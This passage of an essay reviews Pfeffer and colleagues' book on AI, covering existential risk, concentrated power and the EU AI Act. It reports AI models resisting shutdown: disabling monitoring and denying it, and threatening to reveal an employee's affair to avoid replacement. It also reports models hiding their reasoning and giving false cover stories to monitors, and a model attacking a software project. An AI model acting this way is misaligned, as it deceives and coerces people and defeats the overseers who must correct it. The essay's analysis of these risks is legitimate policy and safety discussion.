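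The concern about variety has held up better. If millions of people ask the same few models for ideas and most get similar answers, a society may end up with fewer different ideas, even if each answer is good. Pfeffer and colleagues also cite early evidence that a model's output becomes less diverse when developers train it on text from other models.

### Why nobody can calculate the future

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one moment, and could calculate the whole past and future from this knowledge. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Pfeffer and colleagues see the same idea in Silicon Valley's hopes for AI, and they use physics, logic and human freedom to argue against it.

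According to quantum mechanics, no one can know both the exact position and momentum of a particle, so the demon could never obtain the data it needs. Even with the data, they add, an exact calculation would require simulating the entire universe. Human beings make prediction harder still because they can begin something new. Hannah Arendt called this capacity natality, since it enters the world with every birth.

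All this rules out Laplace's demon, but Pfeffer and colleagues go further and write that the future is "not predictable on any level". Their own examples count against this claim. They mention ancient priests who gained power by predicting solar eclipses, and point out that lasers and computer chips depend on quantum mechanics. Engineers can build reliable devices despite quantum chance because huge numbers of random events produce very stable averages.

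They take their logical argument from Karl Popper. If the future were determined, they write, we could calculate today what people will discover tomorrow, which is a contradiction. Popper argued more carefully in *The Poverty of Historicism* that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it. He concluded that no one can predict the course of history. His argument is about what people can know, so the future could be determined even if no one could predict it.

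Popper's point is also a problem for Pfeffer and colleagues. If nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries, nobody can know that engineers will be unable to build an inventive machine for a very long time. They accept this in the fourth chapter, where they write that new methods may overtake language models tomorrow, or research may stall for ten years, and "We simply do not know." This is more consistent with Popper's point than the forecast that progress will flatten out.

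Forecasters give probabilities, so they do not need Laplace's certainty. A good forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about seven times in ten. AI systems have become very good at this. AFP reported in October 2026, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that September, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

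In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring of 2026, but a year before that it had been 20 points. People knew the answers to these questions by early December, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts over decades. They do show that machines can match some of the best human forecasters even if the future is as open as Popper thought.

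Better forecasts also do not remove the objection to using them on individuals. Pfeffer and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses AI to assess loans. In the German city of Gelsenkirchen, about 20 per cent of adults have a negative credit rating. A system that learns this will tend to turn down applicants from the city, and the bank's losses will probably fall. But most of the people it rejects would have repaid, and rejecting a reliable borrower is unfair even if the prediction about the group is accurate. Greater accuracy reduces the number of such cases, but it does not give those still rejected a reason based on their own circumstances.

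### What Gödel and Turing proved

In 1928 David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his time, asked whether mathematics is complete, consistent and decidable. He hoped for a system that could prove or disprove every statement, contained no contradictions, and allowed a mechanical procedure to settle any question.

In 1931 Gödel showed that the first hope could not be fulfilled. His first incompleteness theorem applies to every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. Some statements in any such system can be neither proved nor disproved using its own rules. By his second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Pfeffer and colleagues overstate this when they call consistency "a fundamentally unattainable goal". A system can be consistent, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that it is by using principles from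 outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for ordinary arithmetic in 1936.

In modern terms, Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine in advance, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish and stop or run forever.

Suppose a program H could take any program P and any input x and always correctly output "halts" or "runs for ever" for P run on x. One could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

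When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

This rules out a machine that solves every problem, so a promise to build one can't be kept. But it doesn't rule out solving particular cases. For example, a program that counts to ten and then stops will clearly halt. The theorems also don't limit machines to human-level ability. AI systems wrote proofs of the local smoothing conjecture and VP ≠ VNP that a computer checked in Lean, a formal system. Gödel's theorem applies to Lean, but it didn't prevent these proofs.

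Pfeffer and colleagues write that every form of thinking, "whether machine or human", is limited and fallible. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people escape the theorems' limits, because a human mathematician can see the truth of a statement that a given machine cannot prove. His critics replied that this works only if the mathematician knows that the machine's rules are consistent, and perhaps nobody knows this for a complicated system. Pfeffer and colleagues' view is more defensible than Lucas's, but it means that the theorems give people no advantage over machines.

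Pfeffer and colleagues then turn to a 1947 lecture in which Turing said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. They infer that a machine more intelligent than humans would also be more fallible, but this does not follow. Turing's theorem implies that a program that must answer every question about halting will sometimes be wrong, but it does not imply that errors increase with ability. Chess programs play far better than any person and make fewer mistakes. Self-driving cars, another of their examples, cannot guarantee the right decision in every situation, mainly because roads are unpredictable and sensors miss things, and human drivers have the same difficulty.

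Their argument is stronger for questions that nobody knows how to turn into an algorithm, such as what justice is or how to live one's life. People disagree about what would count as a correct answer to such questions, so more computing power would not settle them. This point depends little on the work of Gödel or Turing. A machine might still offer arguments about justice that people find persuasive.

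Turing's theorem limits the people who want to check a powerful machine at least as much as it limits the machine, because no general test can determine for every possible program whether it will ever do something harmful. Engineers can prove that particular programs will never do harm, though this is much harder for a large neural network than for a short piece of ordinary code.

### Power without thought

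In their introduction, Pfeffer and colleagues concede that even if AI only simulates human thinking, it may develop "a controlling power that exceeds human capabilities". This concession changes the weight of all four arguments. In the German edition, they call this power *Steuerungsmacht*, the power to steer, and add that such a system would in all likelihood never fully attain human thinking.

They thus separate thinking from the power to steer, which discussions of superintelligence often conflate. Thinking, in their sense, involves insight, judgement and a life in the world. The power to steer requires only that a system produce effective outputs and that these outputs make something happen. They observe that a chess program beats the world champion without any idea of what chess is. A system could run a company or direct weapons just as effectively with the same lack of understanding.

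The concession is consistent with the Chinese room and the argument from the body, which concern understanding. It is much harder to reconcile with the claim that superior AI is an illusion. The fear of a machine takeover requires only that machines could have the power to steer, which Pfeffer and colleagues grant is possible. Their added clause about human thinking does not reduce that danger. The words "in all likelihood" also make the clause a forecast, which their own view of the future should lead them to treat with caution.

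But the distinction helps their political argument. They describe AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, more as language models connected to existing tools, such as an email program or a bank account, than as an advance in AI. The mathematics of 2026 suggests they underrate the advance. Even so, how much such a system can do depends partly on what its owners and users connect it to, and people can limit those connections without first settling whether the machine thinks.

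## Whether existential risk distracts from concentrated power

In their introduction, Pfeffer and colleagues write that talk of a superintelligence that becomes conscious, develops a will of its own and decides to wipe out humanity is at present largely "a diversionary tactic". They call it propaganda because it draws attention away from the power that AI already gives its owners. But they also write that the technical control problem, keeping a very capable AI system open to human correction, is unsolved and potentially dangerous. They do not rule out AGI, and in the first chapter they add that it would be wrong to disregard loss of control just because doomsayers make use of it.

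The two positions are compatible if the first is only about a conscious machine that decides to kill people. But hardly any researchers who work on existential risk warn of such a machine, so the charge would not apply to most of them. If the charge is meant for everyone who warns of extinction, it contradicts what Pfeffer and colleagues write elsewhere.

### Good's argument and Hinton's aeroplane

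Pfeffer and colleagues base their second position on an argument I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon fall far behind. Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out AI beyond human control, and that people must work out how to control such a machine before it exists.

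Good's argument leaves open how fast this would happen. Even a brilliant designer needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. That could stretch the process over decades or stop it. But people could also lose control slowly, by handing over one task after another to machines.

Pfeffer and colleagues have less patience with the people who give the warnings. In response to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk, they ask whether an engineer would sell, and fly in, an aeroplane that was likely to crash. This is a fair question to company heads who warn of extinction and keep building, but less fair to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. His figure is also a personal judgement, whereas airlines know from many millions of flights that fewer than one in a million ends in a fatal accident. And the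 comparison assumes that the danger is real, because selling the aeroplane would not be reckless if the warnings of a crash were only propaganda.

### The case for existential risk

The fourth chapter reasonably summarizes what these researchers fear, based on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Developers usually build an AI system to achieve a fixed goal, an approach Russell calls the standard model of AI. But people can't write down everything they care about, so the goal always leaves something out. When a weak system pursues an incomplete goal, it causes small problems that people notice and correct. A very capable system will find solutions nobody thought of, some of which may sacrifice whatever the goal left out.

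Such a system would also have a reason to resist correction, almost regardless of its goal. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it if somebody switches it off, so staying on becomes part of the task. Money and computing power also help with nearly every goal. A system that was better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion might behave well until nobody could stop it. People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, but they might not survive an accident with such a system.

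Pfeffer and colleagues agree that machines "do not need consciousness" to do massive damage. They explain resistance to shutdown as a consequence of pursuing a goal, which does not require a machine to hate anyone. They also describe two tests. In 2024 an OpenAI chatbot learned from a note that it was under observation and might be shut down. It tried to disable the monitoring program and denied this when the testers asked. In the other test, Anthropic's Claude found emails showing that an employee who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that the problem of switching AI off has "gone from being a thought experiment to a reality".

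They exaggerate when they call such behaviour "logically almost inevitable". OpenAI reported that its model o1 tried to disable the monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs, and Claude's testers had left the model little choice but to make threats or accept being replaced. The tests are good evidence that models can behave as Russell predicted, but a poor guide to how often they would do so in ordinary use.

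Sceptics reply that future systems may not pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Developers train language models on human writing and feedback, so the models have at least a rough grasp of what people want. Failures in weaker systems should also give some warning. Researchers who worry about extinction answer that a system can know what people want without aiming for it, and that a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. This disagreement is about how training works, and knowing who profits from AI does not help to settle it.

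Russell's solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them. Pfeffer and colleagues object that someone would first have to program human values precisely. This misreads the proposal, which is meant to avoid that step.

Suppose a machine believes that its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, valued at −20. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 0 if the machine is switched off. But if the user knows whether the plan is harmful and can stop it, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The machine therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the machine is certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the user judges badly. The proposal is promising in theory, but the developers of the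 leading language models have not adopted it.

### Effects on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings make people care less about the harm AI does now, as they should if the warnings are a diversion. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or headlines about the benefits of AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that the public debate should not be "either-or".

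This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading headlines, while Pfeffer and colleagues are concerned about public debate and legislation. Parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so one subject could crowd out the other even if every voter worried about both. The experiments can't rule this out. However, the EU adopted its AI Act soon after such warnings, which does not suggest that they crowded out legislation in Europe.

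One can also put present harms first without accusing anyone of deception. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but gives priority to more urgent harms because researchers have limited resources. That argument is sensible, but its conclusion depends on how soon very capable systems will arrive. In July 2025, the commentary cited some evidence that progress had slowed, but the mathematical results of autumn 2026 have greatly weakened that point.

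Extinction warnings may have little political effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings don't distract the public very effectively. But the warnings could still help the companies by making people fatalistic. Pfeffer and colleagues write that people who believe superior machines are inevitable will also see humanity's end as inevitable, and citizens who have given up are unlikely to demand regulation.

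### Fears inside the companies

The charge of propaganda is about motives as well as effects, and the evidence about motives has changed since the book came out. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

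This is hard to see as a tactic to protect the companies' power. The sources spoke anonymously, several employees accused executives of losing touch with the severity of the risks, and halting training would cost their employers a great deal of money. Some doubt remains, because rumours of a model too powerful to release may also impress investors. But the UK AI Security Institute, a public body with nothing to sell, has raised similar concerns. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test.

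Mills also describes a debate about whether companies should keep future models internal and sell outsiders only products based on them. That might prevent some misuse, but it would give a few companies intellectual tools that nobody else had and make it harder for outsiders to examine the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. People can therefore sincerely believe in the danger and still recommend a response that concentrates power. This is a better argument for Pfeffer and colleagues than the accusation of propaganda, and it gives them a reason to join the debate about existential risk.

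### Dictatorship without superintelligence

For Pfeffer and colleagues, the first danger is the "AI dictatorship" of rich companies and powerful states. They call the combined economic, technical and political power of the large technology companies the "digital-economic complex". The companies contribute data, computing power and the platforms where people get their information, and the state contributes contracts and freedom from regulation. The result would be algocracy, or rule by algorithms.

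They consider this so dangerous because of how they understand power. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance to assert one's will even against resistance. Pfeffer and colleagues think digital power is above all the ability to shape what other people want, so that no resistance arises. A government that can do this needs less open violence, and many citizens may not notice that they have lost anything.

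In the Netherlands, authorities used a fairly simple automated system to look for fraud in child benefit claims. It led to false accusations, especially against poor families and ethnic minorities, and many of these families ended up with huge debts. Authorities took more than a thousand children from their parents. The case supports the claim that AI can ruin lives without being superintelligent, but it does not show that a democracy using such systems will become a dictatorship. The government eventually resigned over the scandal, and no alliance with a technology company was involved.

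The American examples are closer to the alliance described. The immigration agency ICE uses Palantir software to find people for deportation, and employees of Elon Musk's cost-cutting office DOGE wrote a program to dismiss civil servants automatically. Musk also told Tesla's shareholders that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without control over it, and they approved a pay plan that could make him worth about $1 trillion. These cases show how closely business and government have become connected, but they don't yet amount to a dictatorship, since elections continue and companies still face lawsuits.

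Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom refuse orders. If obedient machines could do their work, this limit on tyranny would disappear. Today's AI can be used for surveillance and manipulation and can replace some clerks and analysts, but replacing a whole army or civil service would require something much closer to AGI. Pfeffer and colleagues therefore underestimate how far concentrated power, the danger they put first, depends on AI progress that they tend to doubt.

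They also fear that permanent surveillance could prevent any return to democracy. That would be an existential catastrophe as many researchers use the term, since humanity would survive but permanently lose control of its future. Bostrom and others have long counted lasting tyranny among the existential risks. Extreme concentration of power is itself a form of existential risk, which matters when asking whether existential risk distracts from concentrated power.

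### The proposed remedies

Pfeffer and colleagues want "smart regulation", meaning strict rules for monopolists and more freedom for small and medium-sized companies. Above all, they want the EU to enforce its existing laws on data protection, competition and online platforms, because they blame weak enforcement for much of American companies' power in Europe. They have little faith in voluntary promises. Governments, companies and international organisations have published more than 80 codes of ethics for AI, but Pfeffer and colleagues see no evidence that these have changed how the largest companies behave.

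They also demand that independent experts certify any system that affects human rights before anyone uses it, and that people be able to challenge its decisions in court. The AI Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, so independent certification would be a substantial change.

The right to a human decision already partly exists, since the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by machines, with several exceptions. But requiring a human to sign off may not achieve much. Pfeffer and colleagues cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they would have decided differently on their own. The right would therefore have to guarantee an official with enough time to examine the case and the authority to overrule the machine.

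Pfeffer and colleagues also want European digital sovereignty, which would reduce the risk that a foreign government or company uses Europe's dependence to threaten it. They put Europe's dependence on American technology for creating and running software at 80 per cent. European courts could enforce the law more easily against European suppliers, but that alone would not make those suppliers safer. A European company that joined the race for AGI would face the same control problem as OpenAI.

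Pfeffer and colleagues argue that lawmakers should not wait for proof of harm. They follow Hans Jonas, who argued that when nobody can predict a technology's consequences, the possibility of very great damage is reason enough to act. This is a strong argument for early regulation, but it applies at least as well to extinction as to disinformation. If they took it seriously, they would have to treat the unsolved control problem as a reason to act now.

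They are also too dismissive of public institutes for AI safety research, which they see as a way of making taxpayers pay for the companies' risks. They attribute the idea to Boris Johnson, although Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in 2023. Regulators need experts who can test a model without relying on its developer, and such institutes can employ them.

### Where the AI Act stands

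The AI Act already bans some of the practices Pfeffer and colleagues fear. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including manipulative AI, social scoring and some predictions that a person will commit a crime. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, followed in December 2026. The Act allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and assessing borrowers, under conditions.

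Most of those conditions do not apply yet. EU member states voted on 29 June 2026 to adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

Pfeffer and colleagues, who wrote before the vote, suspected that the Commission was giving in to lobbyists. The amendment also had a practical reason. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies responsible for the technical standards had missed two deadlines and had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Companies would have had to meet requirements without knowing exactly how to prove compliance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock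 and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite position. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and Brussels has only postponed the problem.

### Whether regulation would solve alignment and control

In the introduction, Pfeffer and colleagues write that democratically regulated AI would solve both the control problem and the alignment problem (making an AI system's goals and actions fit human values and law), though they admit that both solutions are a long way off. In the fourth chapter, however, they write that people can't control a superintelligence, because inferior beings by definition cannot control a superior power. If that were true, a law could solve the control problem only by preventing anyone from building a superintelligence.

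The argument from definition is too hasty. A machine could be far more capable than people and still accept correction, which is what Good meant by "docile". But nobody knows how to ensure this, and passing a law wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. Aviation law works because engineers know how to build aeroplanes that stay in the air. In 1800 nobody did, so a law requiring passenger aeroplanes to be safe would have amounted to a ban on flying.

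Legislators can still require companies to prove that a system is safe before they release it, make them liable for damage, fund research and forbid the most dangerous projects. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. Such rules can give researchers time to find a technical solution, but they cannot replace such a solution.

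A technical solution would not be enough either. If engineers learned to build a superintelligence that reliably did what its owner wanted, the owner could become more powerful than any government. Pfeffer and colleagues therefore add a political control problem, the question of who controls the people who control the machine. This is their most useful contribution to the debate, because a company could make the political problem worse by fully solving the technical one.

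The AI Act leaves large gaps on both risks. It does not cover AI used only for military purposes or national security, where an alliance between companies and a state would be most dangerous. It also deals mainly with models that companies place on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research can fall outside it. The models that frighten Mills's sources are of this kind. Public inspectors with access to these models could check whether they accept correction and find out what the companies use them for.
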